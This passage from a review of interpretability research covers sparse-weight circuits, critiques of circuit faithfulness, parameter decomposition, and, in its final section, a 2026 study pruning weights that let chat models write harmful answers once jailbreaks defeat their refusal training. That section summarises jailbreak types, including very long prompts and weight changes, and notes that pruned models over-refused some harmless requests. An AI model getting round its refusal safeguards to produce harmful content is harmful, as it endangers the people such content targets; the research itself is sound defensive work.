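2. Two neurons in the first MLP read this record. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it gives the type.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies the type from there.
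4. A positive copied value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises the logit of `')`.

Suppose, for example, that the query is 2 and the key is 3 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The attention score is then 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of the others, so the opening mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) ≈ 98% of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about +0.98 or −0.98.

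Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant across the whole pretraining text. This raised the model's loss only 18% as much as setting the query to zero did, so the head uses little information from that channel beyond this constant. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning on all kinds of code.

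### Counting brackets by averaging

A second circuit determines whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, and a head in layer 2 combines them into one value that detects open brackets. Because its query is close to zero, the head attends to all earlier tokens equally and writes the average of this value as a measure of nesting depth.

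A head in layer 4 uses the depth to detect whether the list is nested. It has an attention sink, a learned number that takes up attention without contributing any output. The depth sets the head's query. In a flat list, the query is weak and nearly all the attention goes to the sink, so the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list, the query is strong enough to overcome the sink, and the head raises the logit of `]]`.

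The circuit counts open brackets by averaging over tokens, so the same number of brackets gives a smaller value in a longer context. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should treat the nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full, unpruned model. It did predict a single bracket on long nested lists, and its errors varied with the size of the depth signal. When they put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

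These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's low loss because they concern the whole model on prompts not used for pruning. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, perhaps because they too count by averaging, though a long list could confuse them for other reasons.

The full circuit is more complicated than this account. Gao and colleagues removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. The six channels described here have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without prompts written for the task. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple.

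### Smaller circuits, expensive models

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The main measure of size is the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models because pruning removes nodes, and in a dense model every edge between the remaining nodes survives. Ten channels and ten neurons would have 100 edges between them in a dense model, but perhaps a dozen in a sparse one. Counting edges is still reasonable, because a person who wants to understand the circuit has to read them.

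Gao and colleagues also ablated each circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. The researchers could not sustain this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Much of this difference comes from hardware. An H100 graphics processor performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on work that doesn't fit into such blocks, such as computing with scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency. The November 2026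 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the size limit and the extra compute as unsolved problems.

Limiting activations instead of weights can also produce small circuits. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at each token. On 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons recovered 95% of the probability the model gave its prediction, and the median was 12. But each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas the circuit for quotation marks has to work on every prompt in its task.

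### Bridges to dense models

Since nobody is likely to deploy a sparse model, Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to explain a dense model. They trained the two models to correspond through bridges, with one bridge before each attention and MLP stage. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other takes over through a bridge, for matching the dense model's output. With L places to switch, there are 2^L possible mixtures, so the researchers trained only on those with a single switch.

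A change to one channel of the sparse model then translates into a change to the dense model:

change = strength × (channel's value on the counterfactual − its present value) × the bridge's vector for that channel

where the strength runs from 0 to 1. In a four-layer sparse model, the researchers found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double mark and added the change towards a single one. The probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat `return True` like `while True`, raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

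The edits show that the dense model uses a direction for the type of quotation mark, but they do not show that it computes the answer through the same steps as the sparse model, since a direction found with a linear probe might have worked as well.

Others have made existing models sparser instead of training new ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as a node. The method matched a transcoder's accuracy with less than 1% as much data, and its circuits generally had fewer connections. It worked on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and on all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small after some fine-tuning. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention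 via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes only the attention patterns of a pretrained model sparse, and reports circuits orders of magnitude smaller than those in the dense original.

### A circuit for a task that makes no sense

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two tasks, all three sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, and on a third task, two of them did. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage does not depend on which of the two is used to measure size. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they misrepresented the models they came from.

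The simplest test used a task that no model would have learned. In the real task, "when leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he", and the same sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers with a cross-entropy below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95%. This circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

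The larger number is somewhat reassuring, since the real mechanism was easier to find than an invented one. But a 30-node circuit would normally count as a success. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar masks performed well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. One commenter on Drori's post suggests this can happen because many contributions to an answer cancel out in a large network, and a search that can delete any of them can keep only those that add up to the target answer.

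### Parts that change their role

Drori then compared how the same nodes behaved before and after pruning. In the original model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name, as expected. In the pruned circuit, the head attended to every token equally. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only value channels that were strongly active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the original model finds the name.

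Some nodes even acquired a new meaning. One was active on male names with a positive sign in the original model, but on female names with a negative sign after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Someone who labelled these nodes from their activations in the pruned model would describe a computation that the original model does not perform.

The most damaging test concerns new prompts. It uses sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the answer is "her". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the same answers:

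- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
- choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

When both people have the same gender, the second rule is always wrong. The original model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs whose circuits reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, because they used the second rule.

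The score could not have prevented this, because both rules score equally well on the pruning prompts. Scoring agreement with the original model would not have helped either, unless the prompts included people of the same gender.

### How normalisation helps a pruned model cheat

Layer normalisation causes part of the problem. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the residual stream, so the stream becomes smaller and normalisation divides it by a smaller number.

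Suppose ten nodes in the original model each add 1 to the direction that favours the correct answer, in a stream of size 50. After normalisation, the signal is 10/50 = 0.2. A circuit that keeps two of these nodes adds only 2, but if the stream's size has fallen to 4, the normalised signal is 2/4 = 0.5. The circuit then looks more decisive than the full model, even though its nodes add only a fifth as much in that direction.

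The remedy is to record the divisors in the original model and use them in the pruned one. In the example, the signal would then be 2/50 = 0.04, and the circuit would need more nodes. When Drori did this, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one, so freezing the divisors is evidently not enough. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each case, and an unlucky choice may explain part of the difference.

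Gao and colleagues' search has a similar loophole at the output. It can multiply the final logits by any number, which turns a small lead for the correct token into a large one.

### What the critique leaves standing

Drori's conclusion is only against this way of pruning, not against sparse training. The experiments also differed in an important way from those of Gao and colleagues, who replaced deleted nodes with averages. Drori set them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, but Drori later thought those circuits might have been more faithful.

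The circuits for quotation marks and brackets are supported by more than low loss. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of individual nodes by activation patching, and they used the bracket circuit to predict errors that the unpruned model then made. The critique is more serious for the factor of 16, which is an average over 20 tasks, because nobody inspected most of those circuits. If some of them are shortcuts that pruning created, the true mechanisms may be larger. Sparse models could still have smaller circuits than dense models, but someone would have to repeat the comparison with a better search to find out.

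Causal scrubbing, a stricter standard of faithfulness from 2022, requires that activations an explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable, and that a node it treats as irrelevant be able to take its value from any other input. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. Drori considers the standard a step in the right direction but possibly too strict. Another proposal, from the comments on the post, is to let an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate.

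Drori also tried a simpler measure, the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that a circuit contains, and every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and seemed only to keep later activations in their usual range, so leaving them out may not be a serious fault.

### Reading one weight at a time

Another way to avoid such artefacts is to change only one weight in the model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could predict when that weight matters on any text, not just on one task. This is unlikely to work in dense models, because so many of their connections do nothing useful. When Anthropic deleted the least effective 70% of the connections between learned features in a dense transformer, the loss rose by only 0.01.

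The method sets the weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's prediction changes most. A language model reads these passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule f, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where f holds, then everywhere except where f does not hold:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept where f holds − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

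inverse = the same, with the weight kept where f does not hold

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

For example, removing a weight might raise the loss by 0.0004. If keeping the weight only where f holds leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.75. If keeping it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.00036, the inverse is 0.1. The score is min(0.75, 1 − 0.1) = 0.75, which just passes. The rule can hold for no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that is always true would have perfect recovery.

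The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on one new sample of text, and the share that passed reliably on ten.

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The order of the models is more dependable than the percentages. When a different language model wrote the rules, the rates changed by up to 30 points, but the order stayed the same. The sparse rates may also be too low, because nearly all the rules concern a token and its immediate neighbours. For example, one weight in the circuit for quotation marks makes a closing mark less likely while a string is still open. The best rule about the current token alone scored −0.98 for this weight, because the same mark can open a string or close one. A rule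 that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but they include parameters that are zero. Among the weights that do something, at least 85% lack a reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. If other parts of the model can compensate for a weight's removal, that weight may never seem to matter.

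### From a pruned transformer to a program

Even a perfect circuit depends on the prompts used to find it, whereas a program would describe what the model does for an input of any length. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract such programs from small transformers with ordinary dense weights. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Their version has four main operations: selecting positions, averaging over them, applying a function at each position, and converting the result into logits.

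The method first translates the whole model into a program with a variable for each route through the network, so the program is exact but enormous. This requires replacing every layer normalisation with a fixed linear map, which degrades some models more than others. The researchers then prune the program using learned gates, trained with penalties on the program's length and on any divergence from the original outputs. Finally, they replace the remaining matrices where they can with simple operations, such as "select the position just before this one". A program counts as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the model at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

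For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first translation had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which average the tokens seen so far, use the share of each character as its logit, and output the result.

Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. In plain terms, with "start" for the marker that begins every input, it computes:

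```
shares = average of all tokens so far
an opening bracket may follow if   open − closed < 4 × start
a closing bracket may follow if    open > closed
the string may end if              open = closed
```

Like Gao and colleagues' circuit, this program averages over the whole text, but it doesn't fail on long inputs. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the length. With two unclosed brackets among 10 tokens, the difference between the shares is 0.2 and the start share is 0.1. With two among 40 tokens, they are 0.05 and 0.025. The ratio is 2 in both cases because the length cancels out. The circuit in the Python model compares the average with a fixed threshold, so it doesn't correct for length.

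Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs up to 150. They extracted a program for all eight algorithmic tasks on which some model handled the longer inputs. They did the same for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, like the one for brackets) where the model handled them. They never extracted a program from a model that failed on longer inputs, which suggests that such models rely on something more complicated than a short program.

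The programs also have to pass a harder test than Drori's circuits did. They must match the original model, including its mistakes, on random inputs of many lengths, so a shortcut that fits only one template is less likely to pass. But each model had learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, though parts of one might.

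## Pronouns and brackets: splitting a model's weights into parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also studied a small model with dense weights, but unlike the models of Huang and colleagues, it was trained on ordinary text. They split its weight matrices into new parts, rather than choosing among its heads, neurons or single weights, and trained the parts so that most of them could be removed on any given input. The method also provides a stricter test of circuits, which some small, readable circuits fail completely.

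### A matrix as a sum of simple parts

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the embeddings. The researchers decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They write each matrix W as

W = Σ uₖvₖᵀ + Δ

Each term uₖvₖᵀ is a rank-one matrix, called a subcomponent. It turns an input x into uₖ(vₖ · x). The dot product vₖ · x measures how strongly x points along vₖ, and the subcomponent multiplies uₖ by that number. With v = (1, 2), u = (3, 0) and x = (4, 1), the dot product is 4 + 2 = 6 and the output is (18, 0). The remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the original weight matrix, and a penalty keeps Δ small.

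Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one terms, but no more of them than the matrix has independent directions. Here, each MLP output matrix has at most 768 such directions but is split into 3,584 parts, which allows for concepts in superposition. A part can also span many neurons or several attention heads.

Training shapes the parts to meet four aims:

- together they add up to the model's weights;
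- the model needs few of them on any one input;
- any set that includes the needed parts gives the model's usual output;
- each part is as simple as possible.

The research group had pursued similar aims with two earlier methods. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each part had a value for every weight in the model, so it took up as much memory as the model itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced the rank-one parts. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first of the three to cover a full language model.

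### Predicting which parts matter

A second network predicts how much each part matters at each token. It reads the activations entering all 24 matrices and gives every part a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 has to stay fully on. If g = 0, the output should stay the same whether the part is on, off or anywhere in between. Bushnaq and colleagues test these predictions by multiplying each part by a mask

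m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. They run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from its original output. Training adjusts the parts and the second network together to keep this divergence low, while a penalty on g pushes as many parts as possible towards zero importance.

A rank-one part can still serve two unrelated computations, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. Splitting such a part would not lower the penalty on g, since one half or the other would still be needed each time. The researchers therefore add a penalty of roughly s · log₂(1 + s) for each part, where s is the number of tokens in a batch on which the part is needed. This penalty is 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 for one part needed on 8 tokens, but only 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 in total for two parts needed on 4 tokens each.

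Training had 38,912 parts available and ended up using about 10,000 of them. On average, the model needed 205 at each token.

### When complete removal misleads

Most of the circuit searches described so far ablate everything outside the circuit at once, which means setting r = 0 for every part in the formula above. Suppose three parts contribute +3, −3 and +1 to an output, for a total of 1. Removing the first two together leaves the output at 1, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit keeps only the third. But the first two parts have large effects that cancel each other. Removing only the first changes the output to −2, and removing only the second changes it to 4.

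Partial ablation exposes the problem. If the first two parts supposedly don't matter, the output with random settings r₁ and r₂ is

output = 3r₁ − 3r₂ + 1

This averages 1, but typically misses it by about 1.2. The divergence rises, and training has to mark both parts as important.

Random settings reveal much less when there are many small contributions. If 100 parts each contribute +0.1 and another 100 each contribute −0.1, random settings typically move the total by only 0.4, because most of the changes cancel. Keeping all the positive parts and removing all the negative ones moves it by 10, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the r values by gradient ascent to maximise the divergence. When the researchers trained with random settings alone, an adversary could afterwards find settings that made the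 model's predictions worse than random guessing.

The same arithmetic shows why the adversary needs limits. The 200 small contributions might be interference from circuits that the model isn't using on this input. They would be harmless in an ordinary run, but an adversary that could set each part separately for each input could add up all the positive ones and change the answer. The signs would be different on another input, so the same settings would have little effect there. In evaluation, the adversary must therefore use the same settings for every text in a batch. In training, its settings carry over from one batch to the next, with only three updates per batch, so they can't be fitted to a particular text.

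How hard the adversary should search is an open question. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A uniform guess over the whole vocabulary would give about 8. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a long enough search might only be exploiting interference. The number of parts that count as important therefore depends partly on how long the adversary is allowed to search.

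The test can also miss redundant parts. In the earlier example, where the output is min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1, if a stays fully on, the output is 1 for every setting of b. The penalty on importance then favours dropping b, although b alone would keep the output at 1 if a were removed. VPD's third aim makes the needed parts sufficient under many ablations, but it does not require the list to include backups.

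### Comparing the parts with transcoders

The full model had an average loss of 2.71. With every part on and the remainders left out, the loss was 2.72, so the parts account for nearly all of the model's performance. With only the parts that had some importance at each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A short list of parts therefore preserves much of the model's behaviour but loses a good deal of what it learned later in training.

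The researchers also trained two kinds of transcoder on the same model, ordinary ones and cross-layer ones like those behind the Haiku graphs. In the first comparison, they replaced all four MLPs. For a given number of active parts or features, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder under all three ways of counting them. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to imitate each layer.

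When the researchers also trained the transcoders on the final output, VPD no longer clearly outperformed them. The best transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18 when each one received the original model's activations, as in training. But transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings. The transcoders had evidently adapted to one test setup, so they are a less reliable guide to the original computation, even where their loss is lower.

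To compare interpretability, the team showed a language model several texts that activated a part and one that did not, then asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's parts did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, as long as importance values below 0.1 were ignored, and better than transcoders trained on the output.

VPD's clearest advantage is that it resists feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a general feature into narrower ones. In the extreme case, a method could create a separate part for every training text and mark only that part as important, which would reproduce the outputs perfectly but explain nothing. VPD rules this out because the parts it marks as unimportant may still be partly on, so thousands of memorised answers would interfere with each other. When the researchers increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed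 between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

A second test of splitting is less convincing. The researchers found more than one close match in a larger transcoder for 57% of the features in a small one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's parts also match poorly between runs of the same size. When the researchers paired each part with the most similar part from a run with a different random start, the directions the parts write to had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. A part with no close match can't have more than one, so the 2.7% partly reflects this instability.

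### Attention without heads

Transcoders replace only MLPs, whereas VPD splits attention matrices into parts the same way it splits other weight matrices. A head's attention score is then a sum of contributions, one from each pair of a query part and a key part. In layer 1 (counting from zero), the model needs one query part on 96.7% of tokens and a matching key part on 99.8%. This pair directs attention to the tokens just before the current one in several heads at once. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attended to them, while ablating other query parts had no distinguishable effect.

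Another query part in the same layer activates strongly on most forms of "to be", but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". For example, it is important in "There is a theorem" but not in "The inner product can be written". The keys that match this query respond to "it" and "there", so without those words the query has little effect on attention. The researchers therefore distinguish a part's activation from its importance.

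The researchers are less sure of the decomposition of layer 1 than these examples might suggest. The layer has only 848 parts in use, compared with 3,709 in layer 0, and its MLP parts interact unusually often, which they take as a possible sign that the decomposition went wrong there.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search for this one prediction. They kept the parts fixed and lowered their importance values as far as they could while keeping "her" likely. With a single prompt, the adversary cannot share its settings across texts, so they let it control only the parts that the second network had marked as important somewhere in the prompt, and gave the others random settings.

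The resulting graph has 150 parts. Edges show estimated influence, calculated from gradients that block every route through a third part. The two strongest routes are easy to follow:

1. At "princess", parts of the first MLP respond to female words. Attention in the last layer copies this information to "lost", where it raises the logit of "her". Ablating the last part on this route made "his" the model's top prediction.
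2. At "lost", parts of a later MLP detect a verb and promote pronouns that could follow it.

Even these parts are not all cleanly interpretable. One on the first route responds to female names and texts about women, but also to scientific writing.

The researchers then repeated the search without partial ablations, switching off every part outside the graph. The new graph had only six parts, nearly all from the two main routes. The table gives the probability of "her" for three ways of treating the parts outside each graph.

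| Search | Parts in graph | Others off | Others random | Others set by adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without partial ablations | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six-part graph omits parts of the model that strongly affect the answer, although it does very well by the usual standard of faithfulness and even works on "The lady lost her crown". An adversary can eliminate the answer by choosing certain settings for the supposedly irrelevant parts. This is possible because the six parts promote "her" but don't hold back the routes that favour other words. Random settings did not reveal the problem, and a 14-part graph found with random settings alone also failed against the adversary.

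The 150-part graph is also an incomplete account. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original 0.586, and the graph predicts "her" with near certainty when all other parts are off. It may also contain too many parts, because an adversary working on a single prompt can still exploit interference among the parts it controls. The experiment is strong evidence that six parts are too few, but it does not show that 150 is the right number.

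For "The prince lost his crown", the search with the adversary returned 160 parts, including 95 of the 150 at the same token positions. Among them was the verb route, but not the route for female words. Without partial ablations, the prince prompt also gave six parts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with those six alone, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something in the text indicates a woman.

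### Closing an angle bracket

In the second case, the prompt is "< u , v" and the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The graph has 158 parts, and most appear to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks.

Attention in layer 1 first carries information about "<" to the position of "v", partly through the general pair that attends to recent tokens and partly through a key that responds to punctuation. This information helps trigger a more specific query for an opening mark in layer 2. Parts of the last two MLPs then select the angle bracket in particular.

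Ablations in the original model support this account. Removing the graph's layer 2 attention outputs reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer the correct kind. Removing each of the two most influential MLP parts alone reduced the probability of ">" to 0.158 and 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046.

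Removing layer 1's attention outputs provides a direct check on the two ways of judging a graph. In the original model, this reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015. In the usual test, which switches off everything outside the graph, removing the same parts left the probability at about 1, as if layer 1 were irrelevant. In the adversarial test, where the adversary controls the parts outside the graph, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result.

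Without partial ablations, the search again found a much smaller graph, with 14 parts, which also failed completely against the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects a large share of published circuit searches, and Drori's circuit for a nonsense task supports this view. But these graphs used VPD's parts in one small model, so they do not show how badly circuits of heads or neurons would do.

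Ablating a part can also cause a large drop simply because the part keeps later activations at their usual size. This is probably why one attention part in layer 3 is essential to the bracket prediction. Removing the graph's other attention outputs in that layer lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498.

### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

If a part really has one job, someone should be able to change that job by editing the part. The researchers found six parts in an MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":(", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and made it promote "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit was

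W′ = W − (u + α û)vᵀ

where û is the direction that raises the logit of "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. This removes the old writing direction u and puts −αû in its place. The minus sign is there because the part's reading v · x is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel and "o" becomes more likely.

The edit worked and needed no training. The researchers compared its side effects with those of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples caused less unwanted change than the edit in the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon, but more across all kinds of text. With 947 examples, LoRA caused less on both measures. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the side effects of the edit and of fine-tuning as similarly low, which is generous to the edit given the 947-example result, though the summary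 acknowledges a remaining gap in performance.

The comparison gives little evidence of how completely the edit covers emoticons, because both LoRA's training examples and the test of success came from places where the edited part was important. An emoticon that the part missed would not count against the edit. The edit is good evidence that the part's description is accurate, but the researchers chose this task because the model happened to have a few parts devoted to emoticons, so it is much weaker evidence that people could edit other behaviours as easily.

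### Whether larger models come apart this way

Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens of text. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The paper doesn't report how much compute was used in total. The researchers expect larger models to need larger prediction networks and possibly more adversarial steps. Several settings also require extensive tuning.

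Even a successful decomposition leaves many parts to interpret. The model needs about 205 parts per token, and the graphs for two very simple predictions contain 150 and 158 parts. The edges show how strongly one part influenced another on that prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's answer from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their accounts of both predictions as incomplete.

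They also assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. They point out that otherwise no method could divide it into separate working parts. The unused capacity in the splitting test suggests that this small model has a limited number of such parts. But a larger model might reuse its parts so widely that every input would require many of them.

It is also unclear whether there is one correct set of parts to find. The researchers compared whole parts, both what each one reads and what it writes, across runs with different random starts. The average best match had a similarity of only 0.28, though this was up from 0.01 before training, so the runs do partly agree. The researchers suggest that one network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case close agreement between runs would be the wrong requirement.

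## Harmful answers: pruning the weights that produce them

Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part of a small model to change how it completes emoticons. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a much broader behaviour, writing harmful answers, from much larger models by setting individual weights to zero. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks often get around the refusal, so the researchers looked for the weights a model uses to write the harmful answer once it has stopped refusing.

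Their method, B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), deletes weights, whereas Marks and colleagues removed a gender shortcut by switching features off. Earlier, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed whole neurons that mattered more for an unwanted capability than for the model's overall performance. B-TAP makes a similar comparison for single weights.

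### Scoring a weight

The researchers first collected 412 harmful requests, with answers written by a copy of the model that no longer refused. For each pair, they computed the loss

L = −log p(answer | request)

which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. Each weight W then gets a score, averaged over the pairs:

score = W · ∂L/∂W

Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W. For a small change, the loss changes by the size of the change times the slope, so

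ΔL ≈ −W · ∂L/∂W = −score

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.1, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer to about 90% of its former value (e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90). If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. B-TAP prunes only weights with negative scores, whereas a method that ignored the sign would treat both cases alike.

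This is the same first-order estimate as in edge attribution patching, applied to weights. Because B-TAP always replaces a weight with zero, it needs no counterfactual prompt.

It also has the same weaknesses, such as overlooking parts that can take over for each other. Orgad and colleagues therefore use the scores only to choose the weights, and then test the pruned model directly.

### Sparing the weights that other tasks need

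A harmful answer is still written in ordinary English, so many of the weights behind it also support harmless answers. To protect these, the researchers computed a second set of scores on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. Here they used absolute values, because they wanted to leave alone any weight with a large effect on ordinary text, whatever its direction. B-TAP then prunes

(top q of weights for harmful answers) − (top p of weights for ordinary answers)

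where the minus sign means that any weight in both groups is spared. Suppose weight A scores −0.10 on harmful answers and 0.01 on ordinary ones, while weight B scores −0.12 and 0.30. B matters slightly more for harmful answers, but removing it would probably damage everything else, so B-TAP prunes only A.

The researchers chose p and q by trying many combinations on 100 further requests. They kept the combination with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, among those with a harmfulness score below 0.1. If none scored below 0.1, they chose the least harmful combination that lost no more than a tenth of the accuracy. Results on those 100 requests are therefore somewhat too favorable, and results on new requests are better evidence.

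### How far harmful answers fell

The main tests used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. B-TAP removed roughly 0.0005 to 0.001% of their parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on how readily the model complied and how specific and relevant its information was.

Orgad and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak, from altered prompts to changes in the model's weights. The table shows average harmfulness under the strongest combination in the main tests, which disables the model's ability to refuse. The validation figures come from the best setting that lowered the TriviaQA score by no more than five percentage points.

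| Model | Validation requests, original | Validation requests, pruned | New requests, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The original Llama scored 0.67 on the new requests, so pruning roughly halved its harmfulness. The pruned 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.46, so it must still have given many usable answers. Pruning clearly impairs harmful answers under this attack, but by much less than in validation.

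Across five other kinds of attack, the reduction ranged from 32% to more than 99%. Pruning protected Llama least against very long prompts, where its score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24. At one intermediate length, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original.

When the pruned models could not refuse, they often produced repetitive or meaningless text. Their answers to trivia questions were as coherent as before pruning, so pruning had not damaged their writing in general.

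### The cost to harmless requests

Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of language-understanding tests fell from 63% to 58%. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

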